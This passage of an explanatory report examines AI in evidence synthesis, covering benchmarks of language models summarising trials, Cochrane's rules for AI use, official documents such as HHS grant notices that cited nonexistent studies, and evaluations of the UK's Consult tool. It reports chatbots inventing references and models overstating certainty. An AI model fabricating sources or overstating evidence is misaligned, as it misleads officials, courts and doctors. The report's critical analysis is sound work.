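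The formula cannot detect the bias, because a biased trial can produce the same numbers as a sound one. A reviewer has to read how the investigators ran the trial. In the case of the older patients, "no clear effect" would describe neither age group well. The two trials in younger patients together give a risk ratio of 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96), while the trial in older patients gives 1.28 (0.96 to 1.72). Reviewers could report the groups separately, or use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between trials and would widen the overall interval to between 0.66 and 1.28. Either way, they have to judge whether age plausibly explains the difference.

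### Early tests of synthesis

In 2023, language models were much better at summarising one trial than at combining several. Shaib, Li and colleagues had GPT-3 summarise 100 newly published articles on randomised trials (*Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, 2023). Three people with medical training checked every summary and found most of them coherent and useful. The faults were mostly minor omissions.

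The researchers then gave GPT-3 the abstracts behind 50 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews. The sources supported most of the model's conclusions, but more than half disagreed with the Cochrane authors' conclusions. GPT-3 reported a benefit in most cases, while the Cochrane authors were more cautious.

The method may be partly at fault. The abstracts were often too long for GPT-3 to process together, so it summarised each one first and then combined the summaries. A summary that says "the difference was not significant" omits the figures −0.25 and 0.15, and nobody can pool the result without them. The Cochrane reviewers also had more than abstracts to work from.

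Automatic scoring can miss errors in medical summaries. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) compared six systems that wrote conclusions for Cochrane reviews. The usual scores reward similarity to a reference text. One of them, ROUGE, counts shared words, so "the drug reduces deaths" and "the drug does not reduce deaths" get similar scores. The system that human raters liked best came fifth of six on ROUGE, and the one they liked least came second. Six systems are too few to measure a correlation well, but they show that a bad summary can score highly.

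The systems also repeated stock phrases. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70 per cent of one system's summaries. The repeated phrases included statements about the strength of the evidence, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". A system that repeats this statement will often be right, because it is also common in Cochrane reviews.

### Models given the same studies as the experts

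Polzak and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to avoid the scoring problem. They asked 24 models about 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question had five possible answers: the outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, the effect was uncertain, or there were too few data to say. The models received the studies the reviewers had used, but only the abstracts for about two-thirds of the articles.

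The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62 per cent of the questions (95 per cent range 56 to 68), and GPT-4.1 on 60 per cent. Guessing would score 20 per cent. Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to give a more definite answer. Agreement did not improve with extra training on medical texts, or with a prompt that told the models to assess each study's design and grade its evidence.

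DeepSeek V3 was right 92 per cent of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, but only 41 per cent of the time when none did. The second group includes cases like the three heart-attack trials, as well as cases in which weak studies reported a benefit and the reviewers did not believe them. The comparison is partly circular, however, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study showed. If it misread a study the first time, it probably misread it again.

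Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, lack scepticism towards poor evidence. The results fit that conclusion, but no other experts answered the same questions, so nobody knows how often human experts would have matched the reviewers. Wang and colleagues point out that reviews by different teams can conflict. Even so, 62 per cent agreement is too low for a guideline. The models date from spring 2025 and their successors may do much better, so the test's design is now more useful than its results are as a measure of current ability.

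### Finding and choosing the studies

A summary can also go wrong at screening, when reviewers decide which studies to include. The most impressive results come from otto-SR, a system described in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. It identified 96.7 per cent of the relevant articles, against 81.7 per cent for pairs of human reviewers, and rejected irrelevant ones about as reliably as they did. It also extracted data more accurately, at 93.1 per cent against 79.7 per cent. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system uses older models such as GPT-4.1, and its developers have not released it to the public.

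The team then had otto-SR redo and update all 12 reviews in an issue of Cochrane reviews, which took two days. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. An update also picks up work published after the original search, so the difference doesn't mean that Cochrane missed 50 studies. After two people had checked the system's output, the new meta-analyses showed a significant effect in two reviews that had not found one, and no significant effect in one review that had. Changed results in three of 12 reviews are a good reason to update reviews more often, whether people or software do the work.

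*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested other systems and found much worse results. It gave them the questions behind 86 published meta-analyses, some outside medicine, and 140,585 articles to search. The best search tool gave the models 92 per cent of the right studies. Yet the final reports listed at most 51 per cent of them, and their conclusions had the right direction (positive, negative or mixed) in only 51 to 62 per cent of cases.

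When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the right studies, its reports still listed just 48 per cent of them, so searching was not the main obstacle. Some of the unlisted studies may have influenced the text. But if a model does ignore half the studies, that can reverse a conclusion. In the heart-attack example, a summary based on one of the three trials would find no significant effect.

How a system screens studies probably explains much of the difference. Most of the systems in *MetaSyn* wrote a report directly from titles and abstracts, without deciding separately on each study. One did screen explicitly, but it had to write its own criteria and rejected about half of the right studies it had found. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) had two different models independently judge every article against fixed criteria, with a third model to settle disagreements over full texts.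 Judging by their published scores, this kept about 96 per cent of the relevant articles at each stage, close to otto-SR's figure, though the test was small. A doctor who asks a chatbot to "summarise the evidence" is likely to get something closer to the *MetaSyn* approach.

### Right numbers in the wrong place

A review depends on copying the correct figures from each study. Xie, Li and colleagues traced what happens when an AI system copies the wrong ones. One of the trials in their test, SELECT2, compared drugs plus clot-removal surgery with drugs alone after a large stroke. The review needed deaths within 90 days, which were 68 of 177 patients with surgery and 71 of 171 without. OpenHands, a general-purpose AI agent, instead entered deaths in hospital, which were 42 of 178 with surgery and 44 of 174 without.

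Both sets of numbers are in the literature, so a check for invented figures would not catch the mistake. The risk ratio hardly changes, from 0.925 to 0.933, but the wrong set has fewer deaths, so the trial would get about half the weight it should have in the pooled estimate. A doctor who read the review would also think that about 24 per cent of the surgical patients died, when 38 per cent did. In another trial, a system called meta-pipe entered 58 patients as dead or severely disabled instead of 36, and the error carried through the calculations into the finished manuscript.

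*MetaRigor* is designed to prevent such errors by recording the population, comparison, outcome, time point and source location for each number. A language model interprets the text, and ordinary software does the arithmetic and applies the fixed rules. In seven cases that started with data extraction, the final output contained 72 per cent of 2,133 reference facts, compared with 61 per cent for the best rival. Of what it reported, 83 per cent was correct, so a guideline committee would still have to check the output before using it.

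The models were also poor at spotting badly run trials. Where human reviewers had judged the risk of bias to be high, MetaRigor agreed 69 per cent of the time, and its rivals between 8 and 46 per cent. These percentages match 9 out of 13 judgements for MetaRigor and between 1 and 6 for the others, so the ranking is uncertain. MetaRigor's score fell to 15 per cent when the model, rather than software, applied the rating rules. This suggests that some of the difficulty lies in following a procedure consistently, which software can easily do, rather than in understanding the trial.

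*AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that divides the work similarly. Language-model agents find and read the studies, and a statistical workflow then runs a random-effects meta-analysis. A system like this would not count verdicts in the heart-attack example if it extracted the three estimates and standard errors correctly.

### Tools for doctors with a patient waiting

Some products answer doctors' clinical questions directly. Polzak and colleagues mention one already in use, OpenEvidence, but they tested language models, not the product itself. The other evaluations described here also compared outputs with published reviews or human reviewers' work, and none involved a doctor asking about a patient. The results therefore don't show how often OpenEvidence or its competitors make errors. Such a product might do better than a language model alone because it has access to more full papers,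 or worse because it must choose its own sources in seconds.

The same mistake is harder for a doctor to catch than for a guideline committee, which can inspect the list of included studies and rerun the calculation. A doctor between appointments may see one paragraph with links to three real trials, all correctly described as finding no significant difference, and might then withhold a drug that saves lives. To catch this, a test of these tools needs to include questions whose pooled answer differs from the individual studies' findings, and to record what doctors decide. Doctors will probably reject bad suggestions more often than members of the public did in the Oxford trial, but this is a guess that still needs testing.

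### Who answers for the result

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews, have agreed on rules for their authors' use of AI. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) set out the rules in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*. Authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain accountable for the content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI, so they can't blame the software for an error such as a wrong time point.

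Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. This covers decisions on which studies qualify, data extraction, ratings of bias and certainty, the combining of results, and text about the overall strength of the evidence. Help with spelling or grammar generally doesn't need declaring. The declaration should give:

- the tool's name and version, and the date of use
- what the authors used it for and why that was justified
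- how they validated it for this particular review
- its limitations and their likely effect on the result
- any financial or other interest the authors have in it

The statement builds on RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three guidance papers by more than 30 authors. The two are separate, although The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* treats them as one document. Several people wrote both, so they are not independent. RAISE also recommends that developers publish how their tools work, how they tested them and where they fail.

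The third RAISE paper sorts uses of AI into five categories. Cochrane reproduces the definitions and part of the list of tasks. The other examples in the table come from a summary by Nested Knowledge, *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. The company sells review software and warns that the summary is only its own interpretation.

| Category | What reviewers must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
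| Acceptable | Acknowledge the limitations | Using an AI agent to get a first sense of the literature |
| Human verification required | Read the whole output and correct it | Drafting the review's protocol |
| Validation within the review | Show that the tool performs well enough on this review | Screening and data extraction |
| Exploratory and supplementary | Use it only as a starting point or an addition | AI search alongside a traditional search |
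| Not acceptable | Do not rely on it | Having a language model combine results across studies |

The last row is based on a distinction that Thomas and Hair make in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*: "Summarisation is not synthesis". As Nested Knowledge explains it, synthesis means asking whether the studies can validly be combined and testing how robust the result is, and a language model does neither when it summarises text. That is a good reason not to let a chatbot write the conclusion from a stack of abstracts, but it is less clearly a reason to reject a system that extracts the numbers and passes them to statistical software. The guidance seems to allow such a system, because it permits AI-written analysis code if reviewers document it and know enough to check it.

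The position statement also requires "human oversight", but this may not mean that a person has read every output. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, says that authors meet the requirement if they take responsibility, demonstrate that the tool is sound and report its use. If validation shows that a screening tool works on a sample of the articles, nobody has to look at the rest.

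### How good is good enough

Flemyng says there is no agreed standard for how well a tool must perform, but lists reasons to reject a tool, including that the only evidence for it comes from its developers' own studies. The published results for otto-SR and MetaRigor come from such studies, so they would not be enough, however good they look.

Cochrane is running a trial that will compare AI tools with human-only methods on about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, dates from April 2026. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and planned to have results in the latter part of 2026.

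The trial drops a tool if its measured performance is below a minimum, or if the top of its 95 per cent interval is below a higher target. For screening, a tool must find at least 80 per cent of the relevant studies, and the target is 95 per cent. A tool that finds 45 of 50 relevant studies would stay in, because its interval extends to about 96 per cent, but one that finds 450 of 500, also 90 per cent, would be dropped, because its interval extends only to about 92 per cent. For data extraction, the minimum is 92 per cent and the target is 97 per cent, and no more than 3 per cent of the extracted data may contain major errors.

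Human reviewers might not meet Cochrane's standard. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone wrongly excludes 13 per cent of relevant studies, so they suggest using AI as a second screener. In the otto-SR study, pairs of reviewers missed 18 per cent. Otto-SR would meet the standard for screening but probably not for data extraction, if its 93.1 per cent extraction accuracy is comparable with Cochrane's measure.

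It is reasonable to hold a tool to a higher standard than a person, because a fault in widely used software would recur in every review that relied on it, while different teams make different mistakes. But if that standard excludes a tool that misses fewer studies than the people it would replace or assist, the reviews that doctors read will be less complete than they could have been.

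## Official documents that cited studies that do not exist

Few readers look up the research that governments cite to justify their policies, so a reference made up by a chatbot can get into an official document and stay there until someone with a reason to object checks it. This seems to have happened in 2026 at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in a dispute over sex education that is now before a federal judge.

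HHS runs the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which Congress has funded since 2010. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), by Judge Christopher Cooper, explains how the program works. For 2026 Congress provided $101 million for "medically accurate and age appropriate programs that reduce teen pregnancy". After overheads, three-quarters of this must go to replicating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective (Tier 1), and the rest to developing and testing new ones (Tier 2). The same law sets aside a separate $35 million for teaching abstinence alone.

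On 23 June 2026 HHS published two notices inviting applications on new terms. Among other things, grantees would have to:

- teach "sexual risk avoidance", which HHS did not dispute means an abstinence-only approach
- teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as "the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health"
- avoid content that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors
- tell teenagers about the health risks of contraception
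- let parents take their children out of particular lessons

Three days later HHS began cancelling existing grants, and it cancelled 53 of the 67 in total, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington, a Planned Parenthood branch and the sex-education organisation SIECUS sued in July.

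### Five bad references out of seven

HHS had cited seven articles in the notices, mostly in support of body literacy. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, tried to find them and told the court that two appeared to be completely made up. Three others were not in the journals HHS named, although articles with similar titles existed in quite different journals.

In a brief that Public Citizen (2026) published, the plaintiffs argue that the real articles with titles similar to those three would not have helped HHS even if it had meant to cite them. HHS cited one of the three for a point about how adolescents make sexual decisions, but the nearest real article is about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. It cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but the nearest real article reviews how well fertility-tracking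 methods of family planning work.

The plaintiffs say it is "reasonable to infer" that someone used AI to draft the notices. Cooper called references like these "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that HHS had used AI, and the filings include no direct evidence such as a chatbot log or an admission. The inference is still strong, because a language model that writes a reference from memory can easily combine a real author with a plausible title and journal. A careless person might get one journal wrong, but would be unlikely to garble three references out of seven and invent two more. HHS staff could also have copied the references from someone else's AI-written document without using a chatbot themselves.

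Some news coverage misreported the ruling. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) attributes the count of two invented and three misplaced articles to Cooper, who was quoting Talmor's declaration. A news story quoted in Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) makes the same mistake. Both titles are also inaccurate, since the cancelled grants were not spared and Cooper did not order HHS to stop using AI to cite fake studies.

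### What the judge decided and left open

On 19 August Cooper granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars HHS from implementing its new policy until a final ruling. Cooper found that the policy was "likely arbitrary and capricious", a legal standard for unreasoned decisions. He warned that his conclusions were tentative and might not last, because he had worked quickly and without the department's full records.

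Parts of the policy seemed to him to conflict with the law that funds the programme, but he did not need to resolve that, and he did not rule on whether the Tier 1 notice violated the right to free speech. He also declined to restore the cancelled grants for now, because disputes over government contracts belong in another court and it is unclear whether these grants count as contracts. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) reports that Children's Aid in New York had expected a grant of $936,700 a year until 2028, which the ruling did not restore.

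HHS contested the suit, mostly on other grounds. In HHS's *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argued that:

- the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge the notices, because they had not applied for the new grants
- Congress had left such choices to the department
- the notices were not final decisions
- courts should defer to an agency's reasonable judgement

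The defendants wrote that they could not, at such short notice, fully discuss whether the policy was reasonable, and promised that a comprehensive review would show that HHS had considered the available evidence. They did not address the citations there, as the plaintiffs pointed out in Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Talmor's account of the references was therefore unchallenged when Cooper ruled, but he had not tested it against HHS's records either.

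The case was still going on in September. Georgetown Law's tracker lists filings up to 16 September over whether HHS must hold back the programme's funds, but no final ruling.

### Why made-up evidence matters in court

A US judge who reviews a policy under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard is not supposed to ask whether it is the best policy, only whether the agency reasoned its way to it. An agency fails the test if it:

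- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view

A new administration can change a policy without proving that the new one is better, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it.

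An invented study undermines the reasons an agency gives for a decision. HHS claimed that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. If no study shows this, the claim might still be true, but HHS has given no grounds to believe it. HHS also can't easily add new evidence in court, because judges consider only the reasons an agency gave when it made the decision. At the hearing, HHS's lawyer said that not every programme would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper rejected this softer version because it came from the lawyer and did not appear in the notices. If the lawyers had found a real study in August, it would probably have been rejected for the same reason.

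Evidence mattered more than usual here because the law required it. Tier 1 money is for replicating programmes that evaluation has proved effective, but HHS itself described a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and a programme has to be run before anyone can replicate it. A made-up footnote might do less damage to a policy that Congress had left entirely to an agency's judgement.

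However, the citations take up only a few lines of a 61-page opinion. Cooper also objected that HHS had not defined terms such as "normalize", which left grantees to guess what they could teach, or explained why every grantee should teach abstinence. HHS had cut Tier 1 grants from five years to two without mentioning its earlier view that shorter grants gave organisations too little time to build local partnerships. When it cancelled King County's grant, it complained that the county did not warn that birth control could cause infertility later, apparently without considering a large body of evidence against that risk. These objections would have stood even if the seven references had been accurate, so Cooper would very probably have blocked the policy anyway.

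### Four other documents

Similar faults have turned up in other official documents since 2025. The table compares how people found them and what happened next.

| Document | Who exposed the fault | Evidence that AI was involved | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS grant notices, June 2026 | Lawyers for the other side | The pattern of faults | A judge blocked the policy for now, mostly for other reasons |
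| South Africa's draft AI policy, 2026 | Journalists | The pattern of faults | The government withdrew the draft |
| US report on children's health, May 2025 | Journalists | Traces of OpenAI's software in some web links | The government posted a corrected version |
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government, 2025 | An academic | Deloitte disclosed it | A corrected report and a partial refund |
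| West Midlands Police report on football supporters, 2025 | Journalists and MPs | The chief constable admitted it | The chief constable retired |

In South Africa's draft, at least 6 of the 67 references did not exist. The US children's health report had 522 footnotes. Vohnoutka, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that at least 21 of its links were dead and several of the studies it cited did not exist. The news site NOTUS, which broke the story, had counted seven nonexistent studies. The White House blamed "formatting issues".

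Deloitte, a consulting firm, charged about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises Australian welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious because the report credited a colleague with a book that Rudge had never heard of and was outside the colleague's field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model. It did not change the recommendations.

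In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group decided that supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, should not attend a match at Aston Villa. It relied on a police report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force had not used AI, but later admitted that the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot. An inquiry by the police inspectorate found many other faults in how the force had gathered and presented its evidence. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired in January 2026.

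The consequences had little to do with the number of false references. A reference to a match that never took place helped end a chief constable's career, while a national health report that cited seven nonexistent studies was replaced online with a new version. The response probably depended more on who was affected, how angry they were and whether officials had denied using AI.

In all five cases, outsiders exposed the false references after the document was released. Officials may have caught others in drafts, but the public wouldn't hear about those. Each of these documents also had unusually motivated readers, such as opponents in a lawsuit or reporters on a political story. A routine report on drainage or parking has few such readers, so the known cases don't show how common the problem is.

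### Three kinds of fault

A reference is sound only if the source exists and supports the claim. Even sound references can mislead as a group if the writer chose only those that favor one side. Some of these faults are much harder to find than others.

**The source does not exist.** Anyone can check this in a minute or two by searching for the title. Only two of the seven references in the HHS notices escaped the plaintiffs' criticism, so a person who looked up any three would have found at least one that was not where HHS said it was. Longer documents need more checking. If 6 of 67 references are false, as in South Africa, and someone looks up *k* of them at random, the chance of missing all six is

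C(61, *k*) / C(67, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Looking up ten would reveal at least one false reference 64 per cent of the time, and looking up twenty would do so 89 per cent of the time. In the children's health report, with seven missing studies among 522 footnotes, looking up ten would have revealed one only about 13 per cent of the time. Someone has to check the whole list, but this is dull work more than difficult work.

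**The source exists but does not support the claim.** Finding this error requires reading and understanding the source. The article on infections among adults would look fine in a list of references, because it has a real author and a title about sexual behaviour, but it has nothing to do with adolescents. Techdirt reports that HHS made the same kind of error in a June 2025 document for Congress on covid vaccines, where some of the studies said something completely different from what the department claimed. People made this mistake long before chatbots, so it is weak evidence of AI use.

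**Each source supports its claim, but the selection is one-sided.** If ten good studies have tested a programme, and two found a benefit while eight found none, a document that accurately cites only the two will pass any check of its references. A reader has to know about the other eight to notice the problem. Inspectors found something like this in the police report, which overstated the threat from Maccabi's supporters and understated the threat to them.

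When both sides take part, a lawsuit is fairly good at exposing one-sided evidence, because the other side has reason to bring up what the document left out. Cooper based the view that abstinence-only teaching is generally ineffective on "unrebutted" evidence, including a declaration from SIECUS, one of the organisations suing. HHS did not respond with studies of its own. Cooper noted that the finding might not hold for every age group or community.

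Cooper was less careful about the programme itself. He wrote that, if the fall in the teenage birth rate is any indication, it has been "a resounding success". The rate has fallen by about two-thirds in two decades, and the footnote for that figure is sound. But that period began before the programme did, and a national fall could have many causes, so the figure is weak evidence that the grants worked.

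Nearly all the scandals began with a source or event that did not exist, as one would expect if people mostly catch the errors that are easiest to catch. The other two faults could be far more common. Their share may also grow, because a chatbot that searches the web can link to real pages and is less likely to invent them. The broadcasters' audit of news answers found that such links often fail to support the text. If a department replaced its invented studies with loosely related real ones, the problem would be worse because fewer people would notice it.

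### Whether the AI shaped the policy

The order of events suggests that HHS did not adopt a bad policy because a chatbot misled it. HHS had already imposed many of the same conditions in July 2025, including the bans on "normalizing" sexual activity and on "gender ideology". Judge Beryl Howell struck them down that October. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Cuts Trump HHS Teen Pregnancy Prevention Grant Conditions* (2025) quotes her as calling them the product of "ideological and political preferences contrived out of thin air". HHS brought most of them back in its 2026 notices, and the government's lawyer told Cooper that the department had changed direction "because of the incoming administration".

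The requirements to teach abstinence and body literacy were new in 2026, so the dates are less conclusive for them. Someone at HHS could have asked a chatbot what prevents teenage pregnancy and believed the answer. But the plaintiffs trace the interest in fertility and body literacy to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and his political movement, and nothing in the filings suggests that it began with a chatbot. It is much more likely that officials knew what they wanted before somebody looked for references.

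The same seems true in other cases. The inspectorate found that West Midlands Police had shown confirmation bias, looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. Deloitte's recommendations did not change when the false references were removed, so they can't have depended much on those references.

Even when officials choose a policy before looking for evidence, a chatbot that invents references can do harm, because looking for evidence can change people's minds or at least slow them down. An official who searches for a study linking body literacy to abstinence and finds nothing learns something important about the policy. If a chatbot supplies a plausible reference instead, neither the official nor the colleagues who read the draft learn this. How often an empty search stops a policy is unknown, and it might not have stopped this one.

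The legal test could encourage agencies to cite false support. Howell struck down the 2025 conditions partly because HHS had given no reasoned explanation for them. Eight months later, the department returned with longer explanations and footnotes. The filings do not show that it added the footnotes because it had lost, but any agency in that position has an incentive to produce something that looks like evidence, and a chatbot can do this in seconds. A lawsuit under this test can still expose a false reference, but only if someone can afford to sue and their lawyer looks up the articles.

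## Summaries of public consultations for government

Governments often ask the public for views before changing a policy, and officials then summarise the replies for the ministers who will decide. The UK government runs about 600 of these consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. No minister will read them all, so ministers depend almost entirely on the summary to know what the public said.

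Traditionally, a team reads a sample of consultation replies, lists the themes, then marks which themes each reply mentions. Consult does much of this work with a language model. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the UK government, built the tool for other departments. According to the UK government's *Consult* (2026), a registration page from July, demand exceeds capacity and a full rollout across government will follow in 2027.

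### How Consult sorts replies

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a description of the process in May 2025, when Consult used GPT-4o. For each consultation question, the model:

1. adds background to the question so that it makes sense on its own
2. labels each reply as for or against the proposal
3. takes the replies in batches, grouped by those labels, and lists the topics in each batch
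4. merges similar topics into a shorter list
5. rewords the topics neutrally, for example as "freedom of choice" in a consultation on advertising unhealthy food
6. assigns each reply to any of the themes that fit it, with a reason

Officials edit the list of themes before the model assigns themes to replies. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live use of Consult, in a Scottish Government consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as injections. Four officials read the proposed themes with example replies and asked for changes over several rounds. They split a theme on "all protected characteristics" into a separate theme for each characteristic, because they needed that detail for their decisions. They found the work exhausting, partly because they could not change the themes after signing them off. Six reviewers then checked the themes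 that Consult had assigned to each reply.

### The published evaluations

The evaluations mostly report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool had assigned):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer's answer is A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators calculate this for each reply and take the average.

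| Test | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two people | Identical themes, Consult and a reviewer | Identical themes, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early test on 600 old replies, 2024 | – | – | 62% | 62% |
| Scottish cosmetic procedures, 2025 | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier test) | 60% | 62% (from an earlier test) |
| Independent Water Commission, 2025 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | – | 55% |
| Disability benefits reform, 2025 | 0.816 | 0.710 | 73% | 65% |

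The Scottish consultation received replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. In the much larger benefits test described in Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 replies to 17 questions.

On these figures, Consult agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but the comparison favours Consult in several ways. In the benefits test, the human figure comes from a first phase of checking and Consult's from a second, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes. When the Incubator for AI ran the same two phases on replies from a campaign website, Consult's F1 rose from about 0.44 to 0.86. Two people scored 0.48 in the first phase, but nobody measured them again in the second, when better themes might have helped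 them just as much.

The reviewers in the Scottish and benefits tests also saw Consult's answers before giving their own. The median check took about 20 seconds, and a reviewer working that fast may well leave a doubtful theme uncorrected. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that a similar tool had an F1 of 0.75 when its answers were compared with those of people who had not seen them, and 0.93 when they were compared with versions that people had corrected. The replies and the coders also differed between the two comparisons, so seeing the answers probably explains only part of the gap.

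The water commission's figures need similar care. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* says that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. If agreement means identical themes, Consult can have matched both groups at once in at most 55 per cent of cases, so its average agreement with a single group was at most (83 + 55)/2, or 69 per cent. That upper limit is 14 points above the groups' agreement with each other, half the 28-point gap between the published figures.

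The same release says that Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. At 20 seconds per reply, they could have read about 4,000 in that time, so they must have relied on a sample or a quick look at the totals. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that 48,345 of its 50,114 replies came through four campaigns and only 1,605 through its own online form. Its policy experts separately read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities, which followed no set format.

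### An Australian trial from 2024

An earlier trial had a much worse result. In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services tested AI summaries for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* describes the task, in which Meta's Llama2-70B summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The model was prompted to include mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context.

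ASIC staff graded these summaries and human-written ones without being told which were which. The human summaries scored 81 per cent and the AI summaries 47 per cent, according to interest.co.nz. The AI ones did worse on every criterion, and one of the biggest problems, according to the report as quoted in Riotact (2024), was the model's limited ability to pick up nuance and context. The assessors thought such summaries could create more work, because someone would have to check the facts and the original sometimes presented them better. FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reports that the regulator shelved the tool straight after the pilot.

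Those scores are almost no guide to how current models perform, so the 47 per cent is not good evidence that AI summarises badly in 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Amazon itself pointed out that promising new models had appeared during the trial. Five submissions were also too few for a precise estimate even at the time.

The model in ASIC's trial is now dated, but the trial's design is still useful. Assessors compared finished summaries with human ones, for the job the summaries were meant to do, without knowing who or what had written them. The Consult evaluations looked at the quality of the themes and whether the tool assigned replies to the right ones, but did not compare finished summaries. A tool could do well on both measures and still leave officials with a poor idea of what people had argued.

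### Thirty legal objections in a thousand replies

Suppose a government proposes that councils charge for parking permits according to income, and 1,000 people reply. Most write about cost, fairness or paperwork. Only thirty, who also complain about the paperwork, point out that the scheme depends on tax records that councils have no legal right to see.

Suppose a tool assigns every other theme correctly but misses this objection in all 30 replies. It marks each of those replies only as "paperwork", which is correct but incomplete, so each has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3. The table shows how the tool would score on several measures.

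| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct yes-or-no decisions about this objection | 97% |
| Average F1 over all replies | 0.99 |
| Ranking of the common themes | Perfect |
| Share of the 30 objections found | 0% |

If the theme list left out the objection, the 0.99 score could rise to 1, because the tool's themes would match the reviewer's on every reply.

The checks in the benefits evaluation would probably not have caught the loss either. Reviewers could mark a reply "None of the above" if it raised something not on the list, and did so for 4.5 per cent of replies. The Incubator for AI took this as a sign that the list was complete enough, because no common theme was missing. The tax-records objection would account for only 3 per cent. The evaluation also compared how Consult and reviewers ranked themes, but left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of replies.

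The published counts for one question in the Scottish consultation suggest that Consult can miss mentions of rare themes more often than mentions of common ones. Reviewers accepted or added 866 mentions of the five most common themes, and Consult had found 81 per cent of them. It had found 70 per cent of the 162 mentions of the five least common themes, and only 5 of the 10 mentions of the rarest. Comparing the rankings did not reveal the missed mentions of the rarest theme, because it came last of ten in both Consult's ranking and the reviewers'. But the counts cover only one question, and the pattern was not uniform, since Consult found 11 of the 12 mentions of another rare theme.

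Even a perfect count would put the tax-records objection near the bottom of the list. But if the objection is correct, the scheme cannot go ahead as planned, and whether it is correct does not depend on how many people raised it. A count is more useful for other questions, such as how many people expect to struggle with the form. Even then, people choose whether to reply, so a view expressed in 40 per cent of replies may not be held by 40 per cent of the public. The Department for Transport tells its staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving exact percentages, and notes that a more common theme should not necessarily have more influence on a decision.

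### Why minority views drop out

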